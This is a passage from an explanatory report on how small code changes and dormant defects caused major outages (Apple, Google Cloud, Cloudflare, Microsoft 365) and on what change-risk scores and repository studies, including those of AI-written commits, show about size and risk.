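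A security flaw also differs from an outage in that an attacker can trigger it deliberately instead of waiting for a rare input. Bellovin noted that the faulty code ran only when the two sides used a particular family of encryption methods, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Adam Langley, who worked on the Chromium browser, pointed out in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) that this offered users little protection, because the attacker could choose the method. The newest version of the protocol used a separate checking function without the bug, but an attacker could choose an older version too. The AT&T outage, by contrast, required two messages to arrive within a hundredth of a second by chance.

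Langley and Wheeler disagreed about how easily a test would have caught the bug. Langley thought it would be difficult, because the tester would need a separate implementation of the protocol that could send invalid messages. Wheeler considered such tests a basic duty for a security library, since testing only with valid signatures doesn't show whether the library rejects invalid ones. Langley's own post gives Wheeler's view some support, because by the day after Apple's fix Langley had put up what he called "a very quick test site". The site sent genuine certificates but signed with the wrong key, so any device that could load the page had the bug.

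Simpler tools could also have helped. The extra line made the rest of the check unreachable, so a coverage report would have shown lines that no test ran. Compilers can warn about unreachable code, but Langley found that two popular ones, GCC and Clang, gave no warning for a cut-down example, even with the option that is supposed to turn on all warnings. Clang had a separate option that did produce the warning. GCC accepted the same option but, as Wheeler discovered, silently ignored it because its developers had removed the feature years earlier. GCC 6 later added a warning for misleading indentation, partly in response to this bug.

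Wheeler's most general suggestion is to start `err` at a value that means failure and change it to success only after every step has succeeded. The extra line would then have caused an outage by locking users out of secure websites. Users would have complained to Apple at once, which they don't do when software lets them in.

### Whether models make such slips more often than people

The three cases show how a single wrong statement can cause this much damage, although the exact line at AT&T is in some doubt. They cannot show how often this happens. The AT&T error became known because millions of people lost their phone service, Apple's because the company publishes some of its source code, and sketch.dev's because the company chose to describe it.

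The case reports also don't establish whether AI makes such slips more often than people do. In the two older cases, programmers misplaced a `break` and duplicated a line without using a model. An agent that moves code by retyping it can change a word, which can't happen with cutting and pasting. But people make other mistakes when they move code that a clipboard doesn't prevent, such as pasting a line twice or leaving one behind.

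A project's history keeps both the deleted copy of a moved block and the added one, so a program could pair them up, list every word that changed, and compare moves made by people with moves made by agents. It would be harder to decide which changes were mistakes, since authors often adapt code on purpose as they move it.

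## Case reports of dormant defects set off later

AT&T's faulty program ran for about a month before two call messages arrived close enough together to crash a switch. Ordinary events also set off dormant defects in large outages at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026. A policy update triggered Google's defect after two weeks, switching off a test tool triggered Cloudflare's after many years, and rerouting traffic triggered Microsoft's after more than three months.

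### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing power, storage and other services. Customers' programs control these by sending requests to an API, a set of commands that one program offers to others. Before Google acts on a request, a program called Service Control checks that the sender is authorised and has not exceeded its quota, the amount of a service it may use. Google's incident report explains how this check failed in every region at once. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, copied the full report to its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

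On 29 May 2025, Google added further quota checks to Service Control. It installed the new version one region at a time, which should have limited the damage from any mistake. But the faulty part of the new code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the installation went smoothly in every region.

The code did not handle missing data. An invented version of the check might look like this:

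```
limit = policy.quota.limit
if usage > limit:
    reject(request)
```

If a policy's `quota` field is blank, the program has no `limit` to read and crashes with a null pointer error. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* (2025) describes this as the code trying to use data that didn't exist. An extra line or two could have made the program skip the check when the field was blank.

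Google had not put the feature behind a feature flag either. With a flag, engineers would have turned it on for internal projects first, and Google believes they would have caught the problem in staging, a test environment that customers don't use.

Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. Google had installed the program region by region, but it copies such data to all its regions within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

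Customers' requests then failed with error 503 (service unavailable). According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, services already running could mostly continue, but customers lost much of their ability to inspect, change or repair them. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they received no warning. Google's status page also depended on the failed systems, and the company took about an hour to post its first notice.

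Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. The May change included a "red button", an emergency switch for turning off that part of the program. The engineers had the switch ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and in place after 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, a larger region, because many copies of Service Control restarted simultaneously and overloaded their shared database. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait a random time before retrying and wait longer after each failure. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases.

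Sources differ on how long the outage lasted. Google's first statement, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces, gives 3 hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record of the notices on Google's status page, gives 7 hours and 27 minutes. Google noted that some products recovered later than Service Control, which may explain part of the difference.

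### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between many websites and their visitors, blocking requests that look like attacks and passing on the rest. In early December 2025, something went wrong while the company was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day.

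Cloudflare's firewall holds the body of a request in memory while checking it for attacks. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that raised the limit on this memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that the firewall could examine larger requests. During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a global configuration system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

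The tool was built from firewall rules. Each rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and Cloudflare used it to test unreleased rules. To turn the tool off, engineers followed the standard procedure for applying a killswitch, a setting that quickly disables a rule. They had used killswitches in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied one to a rule whose action was "execute".

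The killswitch worked, and the program skipped the test rules. It then went on to process the overall results with code in the language Lua. In simplified form, with some names changed, the faulty lines were:

```
if rule.action == "execute" then
  local position = tonumber(rule.execute.results_index)
  rule.execute.results = all_results[position]
end
```

The first line asks whether the rule's action is "execute". If it is, the second line looks inside an object that is also named `execute` to find the position of the results, and the third line stores the results in the same object. With an invented position, the record of a rule that had run would look like this:

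```
{ action = "execute", execute = { results_index = "3" } }
```

The skipped rule still had its action but had never received the object:

```
{ action = "execute" }
```

Lua represents a missing value as `nil`, and a program that tries to look something up inside `nil` stops with an error. Cloudflare's servers therefore answered visitors with error 500, which reports a fault in the server. A repair could be as short as one extra condition, though Cloudflare may have chosen a different one:

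```
-if rule.action == "execute" then
+if rule.action == "execute" and rule.execute then
```

The mistake had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare pointed out that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error because they can make programmers account for missing values. Its newer proxy, the program that handles each request, is written in Rust, one such language, and kept working.

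The outage affected only customers who were still on the older proxy and used the Cloudflare Managed Ruleset, a standard set of rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed. The new setting went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the setting at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later, ending an outage of about 25 minutes.

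Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a change that reached its whole network at once, and it had not finished the reforms it promised then. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) warns against concluding from two such outages in less than three weeks that the company was getting worse. It gives the example of plane crashes. If 12 crashes fall at random over 12 equal months, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 1 in 18,600, so at least one month will almost certainly have more than one. This calculation assumes that the crashes are independent, but Cloudflare's two outages were not fully independent, since both depended on the lack of a gradual release.

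### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook email, Teams messaging and many other office tools, which users reach through servers called network gateways. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateways to fix an earlier problem. The update spread over several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The article quotes a preliminary report that Microsoft released only to its customers' administrators.

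The update contained a defect that led to lock contention. A lock lets only one core at a time use a shared resource, while others wait for it. Suppose each request takes 10 milliseconds of a core's time and the core has to hold the lock for one of those milliseconds. The lock then limits the whole server to 1,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with 8 cores can handle only 800 a second, so a test on it would never reach the limit. A server with 32 cores could handle 3,200 without the lock, but with it, if 2,000 arrive each second, unfinished requests pile up at 1,000 a second.

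These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's testing went wrong in this way. The load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, but the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores, where it used up the server's processing time and memory (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Microsoft executive vice president Charles Lamanna acknowledged that the simulated traffic was also unrealistic (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July*).

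According to Microsoft's final report, dated 20 November (Microsoft, 2026), three conditions together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced gateway capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the gateways that serve Exchange Online (the email system behind Outlook), and demand in North America was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and believes the gateways would have coped without the defect.

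The preliminary report of 15 November instead attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue from the day before. It also dated the Teams traffic move to about 15 hours before the main outage. A few servers in some regions began failing during those hours, which gave some warning.

The failure spread through a mechanism meant to keep the service running. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent that server's users to healthy servers, which raised the load there and made the same fault more likely. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its usual load. This is the same kind of cascade as in the earlier example of ten servers, except that here the defect lowered the load at which each server failed.

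Microsoft divides its infrastructure into isolated units so that a failure in one region stays there, but a separate fault let the Outlook failure spread. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists this failed containment as one of the causes, along with the dormant bug and the reduced capacity.

Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. By 19:20 they had worked out that the load was high because many servers were missing, not because users were sending more requests. By 22:00 they had restarted many servers and tried to bypass the faulty parts, without success. Over the following hours, servers that came back stopped responding again as soon as they received traffic. Engineers could not quickly roll back a change that was months old, so they wrote an update that restored the Windows code's earlier behaviour.

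Users were affected until 16:10 UTC on 13 November, almost 24 hours after the outage began, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that staff of Britain's National Health Service were among those without email and Teams.

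While the outage was still ending, Microsoft said it was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity. Nothing in the later accounts contradicts the statement about AI. But Microsoft made it two days before publicly identifying the July update as the source of the defect, so it's better evidence about what happened on the day of the outage than about who or what wrote the July code.

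The July update may also not have been a small diff. Microsoft called it a fix for an earlier problem, and fixes can range from one line of code to thousands.

### The pattern

| | Google Cloud | Cloudflare | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the defect caused an outage | 14 days | many years | more than 3 months |
| What had been missing | a policy that ran the new check | a killswitch on an "execute" rule | enough load on servers with many cores |
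| Path of the failure | data copied to every region | a setting sent to every server | users moved from failed servers to healthy ones |
| Time to spread | seconds | about 1 minute | under 2 hours |
| Time to recover | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | about 25 minutes | almost 24 hours |

The Google and Cloudflare outages were very similar. In both, a program tried to read something inside an object that didn't exist, on a code path that no request had taken before, and a new value reached every server almost at once. In terms of the testing model described earlier, no test or customer had reached the faulty state before the outage.

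The Microsoft outage fits this pattern less well. The updated gateways had been serving customers for months, so the defective code was probably already in use. It caused an outage only when the load was high enough to turn a brief wait for a lock into a growing queue. The failure also spread from server to server rather than through a bad value sent worldwide. This took longer, but engineers had no single setting to reverse.

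Some of these outages would have been easier for a reviewer to prevent than others. Google's May change lacked both the error handling and the flag, so someone reading the diff could have asked about either. An automated check for blank fields in new policies could also have stopped the June change.

A reviewer of the change that caused Cloudflare's outage would have seen only an instruction to disable a test tool. To object, the reviewer would have had to know that nobody had ever used a killswitch on that type of rule, and then look for code that relied on the rule's results. Microsoft's defect would be even harder to find by reading the code, because whether a lock becomes a bottleneck also depends on the machine and the traffic. A load test on the newer servers would have been more likely to reveal it.

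This matters for AI-written patches because a model or a person can write a harmless-looking change that is correct by itself but sets off an old defect. It would help more to ask which existing code will run for the first time because of the change, since checking the new lines more carefully does not help if the mistake is in the old ones.

### Which outages get a detailed report

Part of this pattern may come from the choice of cases, because companies mainly publish detailed reports on severe outages. Suppose that 20 of a company's settings changes trigger a dormant defect in one year. Engineers release 18 of them gradually and stop each one after it has reached 1% of the servers. The other two go to every server at once. Outsiders will probably hear only about those two, and they may conclude that dormant defects usually bring down a whole network, even though 18 of the 20 didn't.

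The fast spread in these cases is therefore partly a result of how they were selected. It explains why these outages were so large, but we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary change sets off a dormant defect.

The dormancy may also be partly a selection effect. A defect that takes effect immediately usually causes failures on the first few servers that receive it, where engineers can catch it before it does much harm. A defect that is triggered only by an unusual condition can pass through the same rollout and reach every server. Dormant defects will therefore be common among those that survive a careful release, even if programmers seldom write them.

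Companies publish details of some smaller outages. On 8 April 2026, a change by an outside network provider disrupted Microsoft 365 for 27 minutes, and Microsoft promised a preliminary and a final report, according to Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026). Many minor faults get much less attention. The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026), a running list of notices to the university's administrators, includes a fault that stopped some people from downloading webinar registration details.

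Several outages with detailed explanations do not fit the pattern. In July 2026, a cooling failure interrupted some Google services in one European zone for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Another *Google Cloud incident* page from Pingoru (2025) records that, a year earlier, somebody disconnected the wrong network switch during a planned hardware replacement in a Google data centre, disrupting services for nearly two hours. The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outage Redmond does the load balancing shuffle again* mentions a Microsoft data centre where an emergency safety system unexpectedly cut power to some equipment.

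Google's internal statistics suffer less from this problem because they cover many outages that the public never read about. Google attributes 31% of the outages to new settings, but that figure combines settings that were wrong in themselves with settings that exposed an old defect. The difference matters here because Cloudflare's engineers chose a reasonable setting, while Google's policy change contained a mistake of its own.

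### The objection to a single root cause

Post-incident reports usually name a root cause, and in these cases readers are likely to remember one faulty line. Many engineers object to singling out a root cause because the line could not have caused the outage alone. At Cloudflare, the missing check caused the outage only in combination with other conditions. Nobody would have turned off the test tool if it had been able to handle larger requests. If the setting had gone to a few servers first, only those servers' users would have seen errors. If all customers had already moved to the newer proxy, no users would have seen errors.

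Surfing Complexity adds that two of the conditions were attempts to make customers safer. Cloudflare was responding to a security flaw, and it used a killswitch, a feature meant to improve reliability. Such features add complexity, which can create new ways to fail. The post also cautions against hindsight. Switching off the tool looks risky now because it led to an outage, but engineers probably make similar changes all the time and cannot treat every one as dangerous.

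BTW Media makes a related argument that Google's bug was narrow and its architecture was the more serious failure. Google had separated its regions and released its programs in stages, but it let one piece of data reach every region at once. A better check for blank fields would have prevented this outage, but copying data to the regions more slowly would limit the harm from any bad value, including kinds nobody has anticipated.

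Microsoft's final report comes closest to defending a single cause. It argues that the maintenance, the rerouted traffic and the peak demand were all within normal limits, so the defect was what made them dangerous. One could instead blame those conditions, since the defect ran harmlessly for months until they coincided. But engineers only have to remove the defect once, whereas peak demand returns every working day and servers will always need maintenance. That is a good reason to put the defect first, as long as Microsoft also repairs the containment that failed.

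Google's remedies go well beyond the faulty line. It promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags, copy global data in steps, and add the missing backoff. It also promised to make Service Control fail open, so requests go through when a check breaks down.

That last remedy is the opposite of what Wheeler recommended after Apple's "goto fail" bug, which was that a broken check should lock users out. Both can be right. If a quota check stops working for an hour, some customers may use more than their share, but if a signature check stops working, an attacker can impersonate a bank. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone which way a check should fail, because that depends on what the check protects.

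Naming a single cause for each outage also affects how people count outages that involve AI. Suppose a coding agent had switched off Cloudflare's test tool. It would be accurate to blame the agent's action for taking down more than a quarter of the company's traffic, and just as accurate to blame a line that a person wrote years before coding agents existed. A database that records one cause per outage would have to omit one of them.

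## What records of past changes show about size and risk

Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes to a telephone system introduced an error. They used the system's history to check a software expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong.

### One-line changes in a telephone system

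The system was 5ESS, the software for Lucent Technologies' telephone switches. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, describes the data. Engineers had developed 5ESS over two decades and recorded each task as a numbered request. Purushothaman and Perry studied one part of the system, with nearly 2 million lines of code, and counted all the edits to one file for one request as a single change. If an engineer edited two lines of a file and later edited a third for the same request, that was one three-line change. This gave them 72,258 changes.

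| Change to a file | Share that introduced an error |
|---|---|
| One line, all kinds | under 4% |
| One line inserted | about 2% |
| One line modified | nearly 5% |
| More than 500 lines | nearly 50% |

An error here means anything that a later bug fix corrected, from a misspelt message to a crash. Nearly 10% of the changes, about 7,200, were one line long, and at an error rate of 4%, almost 290 of those would have been faulty. One-line changes are common elsewhere too. In *The dominance of small code contributions*, Riehle reports that one line was the most common size among more than 8 million open-source commits, at over 12% of the total.

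Purushothaman and Perry concluded that the low rate supports the usual habit of taking less care over one-line changes. But they also thought the rate was low partly because the 5ESS engineers inspected one another's code. If so, 4% is the error rate of one-line changes made under inspection, and it does not show what the rate would be without inspection.

### Tracing a fault to the change that introduced it

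A project's history does not record which changes were faulty, so researchers infer this from later bug fixes. Purushothaman and Perry assumed that a change was faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines. To identify bug fixes, they relied on a classification based on words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the change's description. According to *KG-Commit* (2026), newer studies commonly use SZZ, a method published in 2005 that also traces fixes back to the changes that probably introduced the bugs.

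Suppose an engineer repairs the shipping fee function from the earlier example:

```
-    total = price + quantity
+    total = price * quantity
```

Because the commit's description mentions a bug, a tracing program looks up which earlier commit last changed the removed line. It labels that earlier commit as the one that introduced the bug, which would be correct in this case.

Tracing a bug to its source through the history of the lines its fix changed doesn't work if the fix only adds lines, as a repair to the code behind Google's June 2025 outage might. It also fails for most faulty deletions. If somebody deletes a necessary check, the fix puts it back, and the history of the remaining lines doesn't point to the deletion. Purushothaman and Perry found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused errors, but they used this method, which would have missed most such errors.

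Moved code causes the opposite mistake. If an agent moves an 80-line block that has contained a bug for years, the history may list the move as the latest change to every line, and the program then identifies the move as the source of the bug. A fix that also tidies unrelated lines can cause errors too, because the program traces those lines as well.

Purushothaman and Perry acknowledged that a defect might be older than the change they blamed for it, but a check of some sample data did not suggest this was a problem. They also counted only errors in the changed lines. If an edit like the one to `process_user` broke something in another file, the fix might be in that file, and the study would not count the error. This probably makes the 4% too low. Dormant defects lower it further, since a faulty line counts as correct until somebody finds the fault.

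Tracing can also identify a different change than an incident review. For Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, a tracing program would select the commit that added the old Lua code, while a review would start from the setting changed that morning.

### Risk per change and risk per line

In the 5ESS data, a change of more than 500 lines was over 12 times as likely to be faulty as a one-line change. Per line changed, however, one-line changes were more likely to be faulty. A thousand one-line changes would include up to 40 faulty ones, compared with about one if the same thousand lines were changed in two 500-line changes.

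An engineer deciding whether a change needs a second reviewer should use the risk per change, which is higher for large changes. If she is deciding where to spend an hour of reading, the risk per line matters more, and small changes may deserve more attention than their size suggests.

Even if 4% of one-line changes are faulty, splitting a 500-line change into single lines would not necessarily create 20 faults. A large change counts as faulty once, however many errors it contains. The lines also differ, because a one-line change often alters working logic, while a large one may be mostly new code. If every line had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, a 500-line change would almost certainly contain an error. Under the same assumption of independence, a 50% failure rate corresponds to only about 0.14% per line.

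### Fixes that were themselves wrong

A change with a narrow purpose, such as a bug fix, can still cause harm. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for post-release bugs were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which, like AT&T's bug, depend on the timing of simultaneous events.

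These rates are well above the 4% for one-line changes, but they aren't directly comparable, because the fixes varied in length and a bug that survives until after release is probably harder to fix than average. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study by Yin and colleagues, quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

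Purushothaman and Perry report a higher figure, with roughly 40% of bug fixes in 5ESS introducing further bugs. However, they seem to have counted only fixes whose lines somebody later changed again, in which case the share of all fixes would be lower.

Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This may mean that inexperience with the code makes incorrect fixes more likely, but only if those developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes.

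### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Most bugs never cause an outage, so bugs traced to code changes are a poor substitute for outage records. Meta has such records because its experts review every severe incident and identify the diff that caused it, if there was one. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in a thousand diffs cause outages, and that the 10% of diffs Meta's Diff Risk Score rates riskiest account for over 40% of outages.

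The 40% comes from an earlier test in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). Meta built the score to replace code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when engineers could not release changes. Meta had first tried freezing only the code that experts considered risky, but this also blocked harmless edits to that code, such as new comments.

The next version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight learned from past diffs, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Engineers selected about a dozen inputs from nearly 100 candidates. They included:

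- the number of changed lines relative to the size of the file, and the number of files in the diff
- whether the file or its folder had been involved in an earlier outage, and whether a critical service used it
- the complexity and programming language of the files
- whether the author had created the file, and how many diffs the author had merged before

The regression does not use the code itself as input, so it can flag a diff that adds only comments because the file once caused an outage, and it can miss a dangerous line in a file that has never caused one.

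Meta's researchers therefore tried language models. The best was iDiffLlama-13B, a version of CodeLlama that they had trained further on the company's code and past diffs. They then fine-tuned it on diffs labelled 1 if the diff had caused an outage and 0 otherwise. Its inputs were the diff's title, the changed lines and the test plan, which lists the commands the author used to check the change. For a new diff, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1.

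The training data covered January 2022 to early May 2023 and included 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 had caused outages. A model could be right more than 99% of the time on this data by labeling every diff harmless, so the researchers resampled it until one diff in six was harmful. They did not resample the test data, which consisted of 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, including 305 (0.17%) that caused outages. Testing on later diffs imitates real use, where a model classifies changes written after its training.

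| Share of diffs flagged | Outages caught by chance | By regression | By iDiffLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Results were much worse without fine-tuning. A separate small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of each diff caught only 22.6% of outages at the 10% level, fewer than the regression. The fine-tuned model also worked in another part of Meta, where it caught 39.4% of 160 outages at the same level.

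### Why most flagged diffs are harmless

Suppose Meta's engineers submit 10,000 diffs, of which 20 would cause an outage. The score flags the riskiest 1,000 and catches 40% of the harmful ones:

| | Diffs | Would cause an outage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

A flagged diff is six times as likely to cause an outage as an unflagged one, so the score helps predict outages. But 992 of the 1,000 flagged diffs cause no outage, and more than half of the diffs that cause outages are not flagged.

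The false alarms occur mainly because outages are rare. Of every 10,000 diffs, 20 are harmful. The score flags 1,000 diffs and catches 8 of those 20, so only 0.8% of the flagged diffs are harmful. Even if the 1,000 flagged diffs included all 20 harmful ones, the other 980 would be false alarms. For most warnings to be correct, the score would have to flag fewer than 40 diffs in 10,000.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example in which the score catches 60% of harmful diffs by flagging 10% of all diffs. If 20 of 10,000 diffs would cause outages, the 1,000 flagged diffs would include 12 of them and the other 9,000 would include 8. Flagging half of all diffs, as Meta has done in its busiest periods, would catch about 18 of the 20 at the rate in the earlier test, but authors would get warnings on 5,000 diffs.

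Whether this is acceptable depends on how much disruption a warning causes. Delaying 1,000 diffs over a weekend to avoid 8 outages may be worthwhile, particularly if the alternative is to freeze all 10,000. Meta (2025) reports that the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes during one sensitive period in 2024, with minimal effect on its services. A low score is a weaker reason to skip a check, because the unflagged diffs still account for 12 outages. Meta nevertheless uses low scores, along with other checks, to approve some changes without human review.

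Warnings can also change what people do. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from a recommended reviewer, though they could override the warning. Reviewers in the second group wrote about 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more diffs, and nearly 10% more diffs ended with a score below the high-risk threshold.

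The trial did not measure outages. At the rates in the earlier test, each half would have contained roughly 70 harmful diffs, so a modest reduction in that number would have been hard to distinguish from chance. A lower score also does not necessarily mean a lower risk, because the language model reads the test plan, and an author might be able to lower the score by writing a longer plan without running more tests. Meta has begun highlighting the hunks that most influenced the score, to give reviewers something more specific to check.

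### Prime Video's much better figures

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, also freezes releases during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score tested there had a precision of 0.926 (the share of flagged changes that were harmful) and a recall of 0.788 (the share of harmful changes that were flagged). The precision in the Meta example above is 0.008.

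Engineers at Prime Video linked about 5% of commits to incidents, and the researchers kept that proportion in their data set, where 149 of 2,980 commits were risky. In Meta's test set, 0.17% of diffs were risky, so a change picked at random from Prime Video's data set was about 30 times as likely to be risky as one picked from Meta's.

This explains only part of the gap. With a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, the score must have flagged about 127 commits, about 117 of them risky and 9 or 10 safe. It therefore raised a false alarm on about 0.33% of safe commits. With the same recall and false alarm rate on 10,000 diffs, 20 of them harmful, it would catch about 16 and raise 33 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 93% to about 32%, which is still far better than Meta's score.

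Differences in testing may explain much of the rest. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The parts were not in chronological order, so a model could be trained on later commits and tested on earlier ones. The risky commits also seem to come from only 100 code reviews. If one review produced several similar commits, some could be in the training data and others in the test data.

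The risky commits came from the 40 software packages most often linked to incidents, but the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the safe ones. If the safe ones came from other packages, the model may partly have learned to recognise packages rather than risky changes. Kurup and colleagues plan to run the score during live events without letting it affect releases, which would be a much better test.

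### Size compared with experience, history and content

The model in the Prime Video study used 28 features of each change, which the researchers divided into three groups. Code-level features described the structure of the code, such as how deeply its loops and conditions were nested. Change-level features, such as the number of lines added and files changed, measured the size of the edit. The third group covered style violations and the purpose of the change.

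A model using only the size features had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.565. One using only the code-level features scored 0.809. The full model scored 0.846, and removing the size features left it at 0.848. Size therefore predicted risk by itself but added nothing to a model that already included the structure of the code. The weaknesses in the testing apply to these figures too, though they probably matter less for a comparison within one data set.

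Older research gave size a larger role. Kurup and colleagues cite a large study in which size and complexity predicted faulty changes most strongly, ahead of the developer's experience. But Purushothaman and Perry cite another study in which the number of times engineers had already changed a piece of code predicted its faults better than its length did.

Meta's regression combined size with experience and file history, but Abreu and colleagues don't report how much each input contributed. Their language model outperformed the regression without using the author's record or the file's outage history, which suggests that the content of a change holds a lot of information that the regression's inputs miss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a model given the whole diff also has information about its length.

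None of these studies measures the effect of size with experience, file history and content all held constant. The evidence supports using size as a rough first guess of risk when nothing else is available, but not exempting small diffs from review, particularly if they alter complicated code or a critical service.

These scores also provide little information about changes like the one that set off Cloudflare's outage. Meta reports that configuration changes are another large cause of its incidents, after code changes. It has started building models for configuration changes but describes that work as less advanced.

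### Scores trained on human changes

Meta already applies its score to AI-written diffs. Adams and colleagues report that diffs from AI sources with a good safety record can qualify for automatic merging if they are in the safest 50%, while diffs from other AI sources must be in the safest 20%. For diffs written by people, the default for automated review is the safest 5%. Adams and colleagues do not say what share of harmful AI-written diffs the score catches, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether the score works as well on AI-written diffs as on human ones.

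It may not carry over unchanged. *KG-Commit* cites research showing that models of this kind get worse over time because the characteristics of faulty changes shift. The test by Abreu and colleagues used diffs from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were common. Some of the regression's inputs also mean something different for an agent. The number of diffs an author has merged indicates a person's experience, but one of Meta's AI tools merges about 3,000 a week, and that total is weak evidence of how well the tool understands a particular file.

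Size may also be a misleading guide to the risk of AI-written commits. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller and more localised than human ones but needed more modification later. A score that treats small commits as safe could therefore underestimate the risk of AI commits. In a much smaller sample, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of one agent's commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits in the same projects. A score based on size might therefore underestimate the risk of one agent's commits and overestimate the risk of another's.

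Kurup and colleagues argue that their features should still work, since nested loops are complex whoever writes them, but they did not test this. A proper test would compare how many harmful diffs the score catches among AI-written and human-written changes at the same threshold. If two AI-written diffs in a thousand cause outages, a company would have to follow 100,000 of them to collect about 200 harmful ones for the test.

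## Repository studies comparing human and AI-written changes

In popular Python projects on GitHub, coding agents made changes that could break compatibility less than half as often as people did overall, but more often than people when refactoring. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) flagged a potential breaking change in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by people, counting one commit's edits to one file as a patch. For refactoring, the rate was 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for people.

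### What counts as a breaking change

A breaking change alters something that other code relies on, so code written for the old version may stop working. Suppose somebody adds a required input to the `process_user` function from the earlier example:

```
-def process_user(user):
+def process_user(user, send_email):
```

Any code that still calls `process_user(user)` now stops with an error.

Ferdous and colleagues took their patches from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents, with a smaller set by people for comparison. They used Python projects with at least 100 GitHub stars and kept pull requests labelled as new features, bug fixes, speed improvements, refactoring or chores (routine upkeep). This left 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people.

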